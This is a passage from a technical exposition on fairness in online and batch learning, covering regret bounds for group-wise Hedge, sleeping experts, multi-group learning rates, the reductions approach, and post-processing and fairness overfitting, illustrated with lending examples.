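This is √M times the bound for a single copy of Hedge. With 1,000 experts and 100,000 applicants, the bound is 588 mistakes for a single copy and 1,175 for four copies with equally large groups. The factor is smaller if the groups differ in size. If one group has 85% of the applicants and the other three have 5% each, the bound is 936. The bound on regret per person is then higher in the small groups, at 2.6 mistakes per hundred applicants compared with 0.6 in the large group.

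In return, the lender competes with a stronger comparator, which may use a different expert for each group. With four equal groups, the extra regret is at most 0.6 mistakes per hundred applicants, so separate copies are worthwhile if group-specific rules avoid more mistakes than that.

### Why FEW pays for every group

FEW, the algorithm for exact parity, also keeps one copy of Hedge per group, and its bound grows with the square root of the complexity term Φ. Even if the comparator follows the same expert in every group, each of the M groups adds a relative entropy of ln|H| to Φ, for a total of M ln|H|. This is because an applicant's loss updates only the copy for that applicant's group, so an expert's good performance in one group doesn't raise its weight in the others.

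A lender could instead give all groups one shared set of weights and keep FEW's correction step. Pasteris and colleagues do not analyse this variant, but for two actions their proof still works with the same constants, and the relative entropy term is counted only once. With four groups, this halves the bound. However, the comparator must then ignore the group and still satisfy parity, and there may be no useful policy that does both. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, and income is the only context, a group-blind policy has equal approval rates only if it gives high and low earners the same chance of a loan, so the lender's regret would be measured only against policies that ignore income.

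### A lower bound under exact parity

The following elementary calculation, which does not come from the literature, shows that a fair learner cannot avoid the factor √M, even though parity restricts the comparator and so might seem to leave less to learn.

Each of M groups has N equally likely contexts, arranged in pairs. There are two actions, and every applicant repays with probability ½, independently of everything else. The applicants are spread evenly over the groups and contexts. The comparator accepts exactly one context of each pair, and its choice may depend on the results. It therefore approves half of every group and has exact parity.

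1. No learner can predict a fair coin, so every learner makes T/2 mistakes on average. This is true even if it sees every outcome and ignores parity.
2. There are MN/2 pairs, and each has n = 2T/(MN) applicants. The comparator has two options for a pair, and for each applicant exactly one of them is right. In n coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about √(2n/π) on average. The better option therefore makes about half of this, or √(n/(2π)), fewer mistakes than n/2.
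3. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives

regret ≥ (MN/2) · √(n/(2π)) = ½√(MNT/π) ≈ 0.28√(MNT),

approximately, once T is large compared with MN. Since this is an average over the coin tosses, for every learner there is at least one fixed sequence with a regret this high.

For two actions and unstructured contexts, FEW's bound is √(64 ln 2 · MNT) ≈ 6.7√(MNT). It therefore has the best possible dependence on M, N and T, though its constant is about 24 times that of the lower bound. For four groups, 20 contexts and 100,000 applicants, the lower bound is about 800 mistakes and FEW's bound is about 18,800.

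Without parity, the comparator could choose separately for every context, and the same calculation would give 0.40√(MNT). Parity makes so little difference because it fixes only one number per group, the approval rate, and does not determine who is approved. Requiring one rule for all groups does remove M from the bound. The comparator then has only N/2 choices, and the lower bound falls to 0.28√(NT).

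### Low regret in overlapping groups

Groups often overlap. A 60-year-old woman belongs to both the group of women and the group of people over 50. *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (Blum and Lykouris, 2019) requires low regret within every group at once. For each group g, the learner's loss on the members of g should be close to that of the best expert for g.

A separate learner for each combination of memberships would achieve this, but ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, many with very few applicants. Using one learner per group is not enough either, because the learners for women and for people over 50 may make different predictions for a 60-year-old woman.

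Blum and Lykouris solve this with sleeping experts, which make recommendations on some trials and abstain on others. They create a copy of each expert for each group, and the copy is awake only when the applicant belongs to that group. With 1,000 experts and these two groups, there are 2,000 copies. All are awake for the 60-year-old woman, but only the 1,000 copies for women are awake for a 30-year-old woman. They add another set of copies that are always awake to bound the overall regret.

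The lender then needs an algorithm whose regret against each copy is small on the trials when that copy is awake. Blum and Lykouris use AdaNormalHedge, which Luo and Schapire published in 2015. For each copy it records R, the learner's loss minus the copy's loss on those trials, and C, the sum of the absolute differences. The copy's potential is

F(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / (3C)),

and its weight is ½[F(R + 1, C + 1) − F(R − 1, C + 1)]. A copy that has done better than the learner has a positive R and gains weight. The same lead counts for more if it took fewer trials to build up. With R = 20, the weight is 0.50 if C is 100 and 0.015 if C is 1,000, so a large group's long history does not drown out a small group.

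The regret bound follows from the sum of the potentials. The learner's loss is the weighted average of the losses of the copies that are awake, so its weighted differences from them cancel out. As a result, the sum hardly grows from its starting value, which is the number of copies, about M|H|. No single potential can exceed the sum, so R²/(3C) is at most about ln(M|H|). Since C is at most T_g for a copy that belongs to group g,

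regret in group g is of order √(T_g ln(M|H|)).

The number of groups, M, now appears only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 experts, increasing M from one to 1,000 raises the bound for a group of a given size by about 41%.

This is consistent with the √M lower bound, which applies to the total regret over all groups. If the M groups are disjoint and equally large, each has T/M applicants and a regret of order √((T/M) ln(M|H|)). Summing over the groups gives a total of order √(MT ln(M|H|)), which contains the factor √M.

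The method depends on counting every mistake equally. Blum and Lykouris prove that if each group is instead judged by the average of its false positive and false negative rates, there may be no policy that does nearly as well in each group as that group's best expert, even with unlimited data. Suppose two groups share 100 applicants who look identical, half of whom would repay. Group 1 has 100 further members who clearly would repay, and group 2 has 100 who clearly would default.

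| Decision about the shared applicants | Average of the two error rates, group 1 | Average of the two error rates, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant all | (50/50 + 0)/2 = 0.50 | (50/150 + 0)/2 = 0.17 |
| Refuse all | (0 + 50/150)/2 = 0.17 | (0 + 50/50)/2 = 0.50 |

Group 1 has few defaulters, so each wrongly granted loan raises its false positive rate sharply. In group 2, each wrongly refused loan raises the false negative rate sharply. Even choosing between the decisions at random leaves at least one group 0.17 above its best value. There is no conflict under the ordinary error rate, because either decision misclassifies 50 people.

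One-sided feedback raises the regret. Blum and Lykouris analyse an even harder problem, in which the learner incurs a loss of 1 for every outcome it chooses to observe. No algorithm can then guarantee a regret below order T_g^(2/3). Their three methods all explore at randomly chosen points. The table ignores constants and logarithms and assumes three groups and a million applicants.

| Method | Order of regret in group g | T_g = 1,000 | T_g = 100,000 |
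|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learner for each combination of groups | 2^(M/3) · T_g^(2/3) | 200 | 4,300 |
| Sleeping experts, one exploration per T^(1/3) applicants | T^(1/6) · T_g^(1/2) | 316 | 3,160 |
| Sleeping experts, exploration adapted to group sizes | M · T_g^(3/4) | 533 | 16,900 |

With 20 groups instead of three, the figures in the first row would be about 50 times as high. Blum and Lykouris leave open whether any method achieves T_g^(2/3) without going through all the combinations.

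Low regret in every group also gives groups a reason to take part, since no group could do much better by leaving and setting up its own lender with the experts it knows. But with AdaNormalHedge, a group can sometimes reduce its own losses by hiding some of its experts from the lender. Using a separate learner for each combination of groups removes this incentive, but may again require exponentially many learners.

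### Too many rules or groups to list

The sleeping-experts method has to update about M|H| weights, which is impossible if the experts are, say, all linear models. Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2023), in *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret*, use only M sleeping experts. Each one is itself a learning algorithm, trained on the members of one group, and AdaNormalHedge chooses among those that are awake. If the algorithm for group g has a regret of α_g on its own, the combined regret in that group is at most

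α_g + a term of order √(T_g ln M).

The method takes roughly as long as running the M separate algorithms, so it is practical whenever learning without groups is practical and M is not too large.

Acharya and colleagues tested it on linear regression with squared error. The baseline was a single regression on everyone's data, with group membership among the features. It could therefore predict higher or lower values for a whole group, but each other feature had the same effect in all groups. In the synthetic data, each person had a shape and a colour. Each shape and each colour had its own linear model, and a person's true value was the average of the values from their two models. The other data sets covered medical costs and income, the latter from the Adult census records.

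| Data and group | People | Loss of the group's best linear model | Baseline's regret | Regret of Acharya and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, everyone | 100,000 | 89.18 | 0.76 | −39.93 |
| Synthetic, squares | 30,044 | 14.12 | 15.43 | 0.63 |
| Medical costs, everyone | 1,338 | 12.10 | 1.13 | −3.43 |
| Medical costs, smokers | 274 | 0.90 | 5.06 | 1.47 |
| Adult, everyone | 49,531 | 1,506.92 | 18.25 | −18.51 |
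| Adult, American Indian and Eskimo | 471 | 9.04 | 3.55 | 3.48 |

The baseline shows that overall regret can be low while regret in a group is high. On the synthetic data, its total loss was within 1% of the best single model's, but its loss on squares was more than twice that of the best model for squares. The negative regrets arise because the new method combines several models for people in several groups, and the combination can be more accurate than any one linear model.

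The method reduced the total loss by only 2.4% on Adult, compared with 34% on medical costs. Acharya and colleagues found that the groups in Adult have similar best models, so separate models help little. For the 471 people in the table's last row, the loss barely fell and was still nearly 40% above that of their best model. The logarithm keeps the number of groups from adding much regret, but a small group still provides little data.

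If there are too many groups to list, running M learners is also impractical. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, replace the list with an oracle that searches over experts and groups together. If the learner knows in advance which contexts can appear, and there are at most T of them, the regret in group g is of order √T_g · T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. With a million applicants, and ignoring constants, this bound guarantees nothing for groups with fewer than 1,000 members. Finding an efficient algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T_g in every group, for infinitely many experts and groups and in more general settings, is still an open problem.

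### Faster learning in easy groups

The batch version of the problem is called multi-group learning. From n i.i.d. cases, the learner must produce one policy that is nearly as accurate in each group as the best expert for that group. An earlier method by Tosh and Hsu, also based on sleeping experts, has an excess error of order √(ln(M|H|)/n_g) in every group g, where n_g is the expected number of training cases from that group.

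Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that the factor √(ln M) is unavoidable in general. In their hard case, applicants have m yes-or-no characteristics, and each characteristic defines two groups, those who have it and those who do not. One unknown characteristic slightly raises or lowers the chance of repayment, and the others have no effect. Finding that characteristic takes a number of cases proportional to ln m, even if the only experts are "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone".

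They also show that learning separately for each combination of memberships can raise the excess error by a factor of order √M. Suppose there are M types of applicant, and each group contains all types except one. Every type is slightly more likely to repay than to default. A learner that pools the data soon learns to grant everyone a loan. One that treats each type separately has only n/M cases per type and gets many of them wrong. With 1,000 groups, √M is about 32, while √(ln M) is about 2.6.

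The excess error can fall much faster if every group has some expert that makes no mistakes about its members. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and allows different groups to have different experts. The excess error then falls like 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 cases from a group, ten groups and 1,000 experts, and ignoring constants, the excess error is 0.09 percentage points instead of 3.

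The result also holds for infinitely many groups, as long as the groups and the experts both have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. The learner considers every function that agrees with some expert on each group and chooses one that fits all the training data. The set of functions it considers can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make learning impossible. But the proof examines mistakes in one group at a time, and within a group each function behaves like a single expert.

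Finding such a function can be hard. Experts that fit two overlapping groups perfectly on the training data may disagree about people in the overlap who are not in the data. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that deciding whether a consistent choice exists is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. This holds even if there are few groups and it is easy to find an expert that fits any given data. The learner can avoid the problem by letting the experts disagree. It uses half of the data to pick an expert for each group and the other half to learn how to combine them. This is efficient if there are few enough groups to list and it is easy to find an expert that fits the data.

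Sun and colleagues obtain the fast rate under a weaker assumption, and their algorithm doesn't need to know whether it holds. Let d be the policy's loss on a random member of group g minus the loss of the group's best expert. The condition, named after Bernstein, is that for every policy the algorithm could use,

E[d²] ≤ γ · E[d],

for some constant γ. The average of d is the excess error, and the average of d² determines how noisy the comparison with the best expert is. As the policy improves, the noise therefore shrinks as well. If the excess error is r, the noise after n_g cases is about √(γr/n_g). The policy keeps improving until r is about as small as the noise, which happens when r is about γ/n_g. Where the condition fails, the group still has the slow rate.

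For yes-or-no decisions, the condition holds if some expert makes the best possible decision about every member of the group, and nobody's chance of repaying is too close to 50%. If everyone's chance is below 40% or above 60%, γ is 5. But the constants are large. With ten groups, 1,000 experts and 95% confidence, a group with a tenth of the training cases needs about 23,000 cases of its own before the fast bound becomes better than the slow one, even with the smallest constants that the theorems allow.

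Learning can take as long as in the general case even when each group's best expert is clearly better than the others on the group as a whole. Sun and colleagues give an example with three types of applicant. Type a always defaults, type b always repays, and type c repays with a probability very close to ½. One group consists of types a and c, the other of types b and c. "Refuse everyone" is clearly better for the first group and "grant everyone" for the second, but the two experts disagree about type c. Learning is slow because the learner has to find out whether slightly more or slightly fewer than half of type c repay.

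### The group with the highest error

A learner can try to minimise the highest error rate of any group, rather than match the best expert in each group. This is the goal of multi-distribution learning, where the learner can sample from each group's distribution separately. The comparator uses the same mixture of experts for every group.

Suppose the highest group error should be within ε of the lowest value any mixture can achieve. With the same number of cases from each group, the learner needs about ln|H|/ε² cases per group to estimate every expert's error, or M ln|H|/ε² in total. It can need far fewer if it chooses which group to sample next:

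1. Hedge maintains weights over the experts.
2. A bandit algorithm picks a group, and the learner draws one new case from it.
3. Hedge updates its weights to reduce the loss. The bandit algorithm gets a reward equal to Hedge's loss, so it moves towards groups where the current policy does badly.

The final policy is the average of Hedge's policies over all rounds. After n rounds, Hedge's regret adds at most about √(ln|H|/(2n)) to the highest group error. The bandit algorithm has M options and sees the result of only one, so its regret adds about √(2M ln M/n). Both are small enough if n is of order

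(ln|H| + M ln M)/ε².

Apart from the factor ln M, the number of cases therefore grows with the sum of ln|H| and M instead of their product. For 50 groups, 2^1000 experts and ε = 0.05, this is about 360,000 cases instead of 14 million, ignoring constants.

Adaptive sampling helps because the learner does not know in advance which groups will be difficult. If one of 50 groups needs a lot of data, a fixed plan has to collect that much from all 50, while an adaptive learner can concentrate on the difficult one. An agency that commissions its own survey can sample this way, but a lender usually cannot choose who applies.

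This saving does not contradict the √M lower bound, because the comparator uses the same policy for every group. If each of M disjoint groups may have its own expert, the bound √(½MT ln|H|) gives an average regret of ε after M ln|H|/(2ε²) applicants, which again grows with the product of M and ln|H|.

Minimising the highest group error can also leave other groups worse off than necessary. Suppose every policy errs on at least 30% of group A. A policy that errs on 30% of both A and B is then optimal by this criterion, even if another policy errs on 30% of A and only 5% of B. Requiring low regret in every group would rule out the first policy.

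### Accurate for every group, but not equal

Groups can receive unequal treatment even when regret is low in every group. Suppose again that the lender's data predict repayment perfectly, and that 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 would repay.

| Policy | Approval rates, groups 1 and 0 | Error rates, groups 1 and 0 | Low regret in each group? | Statistical parity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60%, 20% | 0%, 0% | Yes | No |
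| Toss a fair coin for everyone | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | No | Yes |

The coin toss also satisfies equalized odds and equalized error rates, although it misclassifies about half of each group. A learner can also have no regret in either group and still have unequal error rates. If the best expert errs on 5% of one group and 25% of the other, that learner's error rates are 20 percentage points apart.

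In the example with perfect prediction, no policy can meet both demands. Under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 40%, so however long the lender learns, it makes at least 20 extra mistakes per hundred applicants in at least one group.

Blum and Lykouris prefer low regret in every group where people mainly want correct decisions. In medicine, for example, they argue that it would be wrong to deliberately treat a majority worse because there is too little data to treat a minority well. They extend the argument to small loans, which can seriously harm borrowers who fail to repay. The argument is less convincing where people want the loan or job whether or not the prediction is right, because the first policy in the table still refuses 80% of group 0.

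## From training data to new cases

A lender can train a policy on past cases before it decides about anyone new. If it uses an online learner such as FEW, the learner's regret bound limits the policy's error on new applicants. The policy is exactly fair to new applicants only if the lender knows the population. If the lender estimates fairness from the training cases, the gap between groups can be larger among new applicants than in training.

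### Averaging the policies of an online learner

Online-to-batch conversion, which Pasteris and colleagues take from a 2001 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, runs an online learner once over the training cases as if they were arriving one by one. Before case t, the learner has a policy πₜ that depends only on the first t − 1 cases. After the last case, the lender takes the average

π̄(g, x, a) = (1/n) Σₜ πₜ(g, x, a)

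and uses it unchanged for every new applicant. It can keep a running total, so it doesn't have to store n policies.

Let L(π) be the generalisation error of π, which is its expected loss on a new case. The guarantee for π̄ takes three steps:

1. The learner chose πₜ before it saw case t, and the cases are i.i.d., so case t is a new case for πₜ. The expected loss on trial t is therefore E[L(πₜ)].
2. L is linear in the policy's probabilities, so L(π̄) is the average of the L(πₜ). The learner's expected total loss is therefore n · E[L(π̄)].
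3. The expected total loss of a fixed comparator π* is n · L(π*). Subtracting this and dividing by n gives

E[L(π̄)] − L(π*) = E[R(π*)] / n.

The left side is the expected generalisation regret. If the online regret over 10,000 training cases is 500, the average policy is expected to make five more mistakes per hundred new applicants than the comparator. The last policy πₙ has no such guarantee, because regret is summed over all rounds and a learner with a low total can still do badly at the end.

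The average is also exactly fair, because its approval rate in a group is the average of the approval rates of π₁, …, πₙ in that group. If each of these policies has the same rate in every group, so does the average. For example, if one policy approves 50% of both groups and another approves 60% of both, their average approves 55% of both. In geometric terms, the policies that are fair to one population form a convex set.

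This argument requires all the policies to be fair on the same population. Suppose the rule "grant to high earners" was fair when half of each group had high incomes, but now 70% of group A and 40% of group B do. An equally weighted average of this rule and a constant policy has a gap of 15 percentage points between the groups' grant rates in the new population, even though each policy was fair when the learner chose it.

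### FEW's bound and the factor √K

In the batch problem, each training case shows the loss of every action. Pasteris and colleagues therefore use the full-information version of FEW, which tunes its own learning rate. Dividing its regret by n gives an expected generalisation regret of order

√(ΦK/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where Φ is the complexity term of the fair comparator. With the constants from the bandit proof, and ignoring the cost of tuning, this equals the earlier bound per applicant. For four groups, two actions and 1,000 experts, it is 13 percentage points for 100,000 training cases.

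Lenders with one-sided feedback don't have such data. They also can't treat the loans they granted as the whole sample, because new applicants include people they would previously have refused.

Pasteris and colleagues compare FEW with a learner that has no fairness constraint, runs Hedge separately for each group and averages the resulting policies. That learner's bound is of order √(Φ/n), so FEW's bound is higher by a factor of √K, which is about 1.4 for yes-or-no decisions and 3.2 for ten classes.

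The comparison measures both learners against the same fair comparator, so it leaves out the accuracy that the comparator loses to the fairness constraint. In the earlier example, where prediction is perfect without the constraint and parity adds 20 percentage points of error, FEW's error rate approaches 20% as data grows, while unconstrained Hedge's approaches zero. Hedge's generalisation regret against the fair comparator therefore approaches −20 percentage points, which an upper bound of order √(Φ/n) does not show.

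It also leaves out the constants in the two proofs. As in the comparison with Exp4, these constants make FEW's bound four times as high, on top of the factor √K.

The factor √K may also be larger than necessary when there are many classes. In the bandit problem, K appears partly because the learner sees only one loss per trial. The batch learner sees every loss, so K remains only because of FEW's penalty for unfairness. The penalty's contribution to the bound is at most proportional to the sum, over actions, of the highest rate in any group. This sum is at most K, and also at most M because each group's rates add up to 1. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a factor of order √min(K, M), which does not grow with the number of classes when there are two groups.

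### Estimating the groups' rates

A lender that doesn't know the population frequencies can give FEW the frequencies in its training data. The average policy then has exact parity on the training data, but new applicants will differ from those it contains.

Suppose a fixed rule would approve a proportion q of a group. In a sample of n_g people from that group, the observed approval rate typically differs from q by about

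√(q(1 − q)/n_g),

which is largest at q = ½. The error therefore falls as one over the square root of the group's own size. The table shows this typical error at q = ½, followed by the limits that Hoeffding's inequality gives with 95% probability for each group.

| People in the group | Typical error | Limit for one rule | Limit for 1,000 rules at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 points | 6.8 points | 11.5 points |
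| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |

The last column matters when the lender picks a rule after looking at the data. Among 1,000 rules, some will look fair by chance, and a learner that searches for accurate rules with a small gap may choose one of them.

If one group has 400 people and the other has 10,000, the typical error in the gap is √(2.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.55 points. Adding a million people to the larger group would reduce this only to 2.50. Equal opportunity compares only people who would repay. If 100 of the 400 would repay and their false negative rate is 50%, the typical error in that rate is 5 points.

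Requiring exactly equal approval rates among repayers in the sample can also be too strict. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sample with two repayers from one group and three from the other. A deterministic rule can approve none, half or all of the first group's repayers, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the second's. The rates can match only at 0% or 100%, so the learner has to allow some difference between them.

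They also calculate how many cases are enough to check a given classifier for equalized odds. Their test finds a classifier unfair if its gap in the sample exceeds α/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, it correctly distinguishes a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, provided that

n > 16 ln(32/δ) / (α² P),

where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as repayers in the minority. For a gap of 10 points, a 5% chance of error and P = 5%, this requires about 207,000 cases. The constants are cautious, and by the usual normal approximation about a tenth as many would be enough. But the dependence on P is real, because common combinations provide no information about a rare one.

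### Training as a game between a classifier and multipliers

FEW needs an efficient implementation of Hedge over its experts, and there may be none for decision trees or other common classifiers. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary training tasks. Its method works with any training routine that can give some mistakes more weight than others.

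For statistical parity, each group's approval rate must be close to the overall rate. Each group has two constraints, one for exceeding the overall rate and one for falling below it, and each constraint has a multiplier. The method repeats two steps, using the whole training set each time:

1. It sets the multipliers by exponential weights, much as Hedge weights experts. A constraint that earlier classifiers violated more gets a larger multiplier, and the multipliers together never exceed a cap B.
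2. It trains the classifier that minimises the error rate plus each multiplier times the violation of its constraint.

The final policy picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant, with equal probability for each round.

Like the penalty λ in the earlier threshold rules, the multipliers raise the training loss for approvals in a group with too many and lower it in a group with too few. If the lender is not allowed to use the group when deciding, it can train a classifier without that feature, because the method needs the group only to calculate the training loss.

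The two steps are the moves of a zero-sum game. The classifier tries to lower the penalised error and the multipliers try to raise it. Because the multipliers have low regret and the classifier always gives its best response, their average moves approach an equilibrium. Suppose that neither side could gain more than ν by changing its average move, and let v be the largest violation of a constraint in the training data. Since the multipliers could put their whole budget B on that constraint,

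training error + B · max(0, v) ≤ (training error of the best fair mixture) + 2ν.

This inequality implies that the training error exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most 2ν. Since error rates lie between 0 and 1, it also implies that the unfairness v is at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With B = 100 and ν = 0.005, both limits are about one percentage point.

The worst-case bound on the number of rounds for parity is 16B² ln(2M + 1)/ν², which is about ten billion in this example with two groups. Each round trains a classifier. The algorithm doesn't have to run that long, because it calculates ν after every round and stops once ν is small enough.

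On new cases, sampling error adds to both limits. For most common families of classifiers, Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

- the error rate exceeds that of the best fair mixture by at most 2ν plus a term of order 1/√n;
- the violation for group g exceeds the permitted slack by at most (1 + 2ν)/B plus a term of order 1/√n_g.

The sampling term for the error rate depends on the size of the whole sample, while the term for a group's fairness violation depends on that group's size, n_g. For groups of 400 and 10,000 people, ignoring constants, the terms are 0.01 for the error rate, 0.05 for the smaller group's violation and 0.01 for the larger group's. Under equalized odds, n_g becomes the number of people in the group with a given outcome.

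Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, COMPAS, a law school data set and the Dutch census, training on three quarters of each and testing on the rest. It matched or beat three simpler methods, up to statistical uncertainty. One of these, by Hardt and colleagues, corrects a classifier after training. It left no statistically detectable gap on the test data, but sometimes made more mistakes than the new method did with an equally small gap.

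Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, extend the method to more than two classes and to several fairness criteria at once. Under statistical parity, every class now has its own pair of constraints for each group. With two groups and six classes, this makes 24 constraints, and requiring equalized odds as well raises the number to 168. After T rounds, the distance from equilibrium is at most of order

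B √(ln(J + 1)/T) + τ,

where J is the number of constraints and τ is how far the training routine may be from its best response. Because J appears only inside a logarithm, going from 4 constraints to 168 less than doubles the first term.

The theorem covers only the training set, and τ may not be small. With more than two classes, the algorithm gives each person one target class and one weight, so training treats all other classes as equally bad. But their penalised costs can differ, and the classifier may then be far from the best response.

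In the experiments, the method reduced measured unfairness by up to 92%. It predicted about as well as ordinary logistic regression on five of the seven data sets with several classes, and worse on the two with the most classes. On the three data sets with two classes, combining the criteria narrowed every gap that Boubekraoui and colleagues measured, whereas enforcing parity alone widened the gaps in error rates on Adult.

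### Why correcting a trained classifier can fail

Correcting a classifier for fairness after training is simpler than imposing fairness during training. The correction of Hardt and colleagues uses only the classifier's output and the person's group, so a lender can apply it without retraining. Woodworth and colleagues show that correcting the most accurate classifier this way sometimes produces one that is no better than a coin toss, even when an accurate fair classifier exists.

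In their construction, group membership and one other feature both predict the outcome, with group membership slightly more accurate. For example, suppose half of all applicants would repay. Group 1 contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters. A credit check correctly classifies 90% of repayers and 90% of defaulters in each group.

The most accurate rule ignores the credit check. Even if an applicant from group 1 fails it, the chance that they would repay is

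(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%.

The rule therefore grants loans to everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0. A correction based only on this decision and the group cannot distinguish, within a group, people who would repay from those who would not, so to satisfy equalized odds it must give everyone the same chance of a loan.

| Policy | Error rate | Equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|
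| Follow the group | 5% | No |
| Correct that rule afterwards | 50% | Yes |
| Follow the credit check | 10% | Yes |

For any ε below ¼, the construction gives an error rate of 2ε for the fair rule and 50% for the corrected one. When ε is small, it requires groups with very different repayment rates, so it is a warning about what can happen, not an estimate of the usual loss.

The correction would work here if the first classifier reported a repayment probability instead of a yes or no. People who passed the credit check would have a different probability from those who failed it, so the correction could recover the check's result. Hardt and colleagues prove that correcting nearly optimal probabilities is nearly optimal, which is consistent with the threshold rules for the best fair policy. But a lender with limited data usually has to restrict the classifiers it considers. In the same example,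 a linear score limited to one feature would use the group, and the corrected score would have a squared error of 0.25. The best fair linear score with one feature has a squared error of at most 0.09.

Woodworth and colleagues therefore include fairness in training and then correct the gap that remains. They use half of the data to find the classifier with the lowest training error among those with a small gap in the sample. They use the other half to adjust the probability of approval for each of the four combinations of group and original decision. When the true rates are known, removing a gap of α this way adds at most α to the error rate.

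With VC dimension d, an excess error of ε and a remaining gap of α, the number of cases they need is of order

(d/ε² + 1/α²) / P,

where P is again the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. The complexity of the classifiers affects only the first term, because the second stage adjusts just four numbers. Suppose d = 10, ε = 0.05, α = 0.01 and P = 5%. Ignoring constants, the two stages need 280,000 cases. The corresponding guarantee for training alone would need about two million, because a gap of α then requires d/(α²P) cases.

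This difference is between upper bounds. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the gap after the first stage can be at least of order ln|H|/(nP) in some cases, so the gap itself can grow with the number of classifiers. But this lower bound falls like 1/n, faster than the upper bound's 1/√n, so it doesn't show that training alone needs two million cases.

The first stage can also be computationally infeasible. Woodworth and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems, that learning a nearly optimal fair classifier can take exponential time, even when the comparator is linear. Agarwal and colleagues' method is consistent with this result because it assumes a training routine that finds the best classifier in each round. The routines used in practice are often approximate.

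Woodworth and colleagues propose a weaker criterion that avoids the difficulty. It allows a prediction to correlate with the group only to the extent explained by how each correlates with the outcome. For linear predictors with squared error, the best predictor under this criterion is easy to compute, and correcting an unconstrained predictor after training is just as accurate. But the criterion doesn't, in general, guarantee equal error rates.

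### Fairness overfitting

A classifier overfits if it is much more accurate on its training data than on new data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for fairness. They define the fairness generalisation error as the expected gap between groups in a new sample minus the gap in the training sample. In their experiments on COMPAS, this error was noticeable in all the neural networks, whether or not they were trained with fairness penalties, and especially with little data. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties reduced the error slightly, while others made it up to twice as large.

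For two groups with n₀ and n₁ training cases, their basic bound under statistical parity is

√( (n/2) · E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] · I ).

Here I is the mutual information between the trained model and the training cases' features and groups. It is zero if the model doesn't depend on these data and large if the model reveals a lot about them. A learner that chooses among 1,000 classifiers has I at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The labels affect this bound only through the trained model, because statistical parity doesn't depend on who repays.

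The middle factor measures group imbalance and is smallest when the groups are equally large. With 1,000 classifiers and 5,200 people in each group, the bound is about 7 percentage points. With 400 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, it is 49 points. The bound exaggerates the effect of imbalance, because the typical sampling error of a gap is only 2.6 times as large in the second case. For those unequal groups, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for all 1,000 classifiers to about 14 points with at least 90% probability. For equalized odds, the bound depends on the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome.

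Laakom and colleagues also derive tighter bounds that replace the information in the whole model with the information in its fairness losses. On COMPAS, these bounds followed the measured errors closely. Computing them required 1,050 training runs for each plotted point, as well as cases that the model had not trained on. A lender with such cases could use them to measure the gap on new data directly.

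Neural networks learn from small batches of cases. Because of the role of imbalance, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of each batch from each group. They tested this with three fairness penalties. DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions, HSIC penalises a general measure of dependence between prediction and group, and Prejudice Remover penalises the mutual information between the two. The table shows the gaps on test data before and after balancing.

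| Penalty | Protected characteristic | 250 training cases | 2,500 training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | Gender | 0.056 → 0.042 | 0.026 → 0.003 |
| DiffDP | Race | 0.053 → 0.045 | 0.017 → 0.005 |
| HSIC | Gender | 0.101 → 0.059 | 0.098 → 0.008 |
| HSIC | Race | 0.088 → 0.069 | 0.055 → 0.016 |
| Prejudice Remover | Gender | 0.128 → 0.106 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| Prejudice Remover | Race | 0.159 → 0.144 | 0.151 → 0.142 |

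Balancing reduced the gap in every case, but by about 90% only for gender with DiffDP and HSIC, and only with larger training sets. With Prejudice Remover, the gap fell by at most about a sixth.

Laakom and colleagues see these results as support for their theory, but less overfitting is probably not the main reason for the improvement. The table reports the gap on test data, which includes any unfairness already present in training. For HSIC and gender, the gap without balancing stayed at about 0.10 as the training set grew tenfold, whereas a gap due to overfitting should have shrunk. Balanced batches reuse the same minority cases more often without adding new ones, so they don't change n₀ and n₁ in the bound. More likely, each batch now contains enough people from both groups for the penalty to measure the gap properly.

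## The least error that any fair learner must make

A regret bound such as FEW's limits how many more mistakes one algorithm makes than the best fair policy, but it does not show whether a better algorithm could make fewer. Theorists address that question with minimax lower bounds, which apply to every possible learner. For batch classification, these bounds show that a fairness constraint often makes learning no harder if the lender may use the applicant's group, but can make it much harder if the lender may not.

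### What a minimax lower bound measures

A learner's worst-case error over a class of populations is its largest expected extra error, after n training cases, on any population in the class. The class might contain all populations in which the chance of repaying changes smoothly with income. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any learner can achieve. A learner is minimax optimal if its worst-case error is at most a constant multiple of the minimax error.

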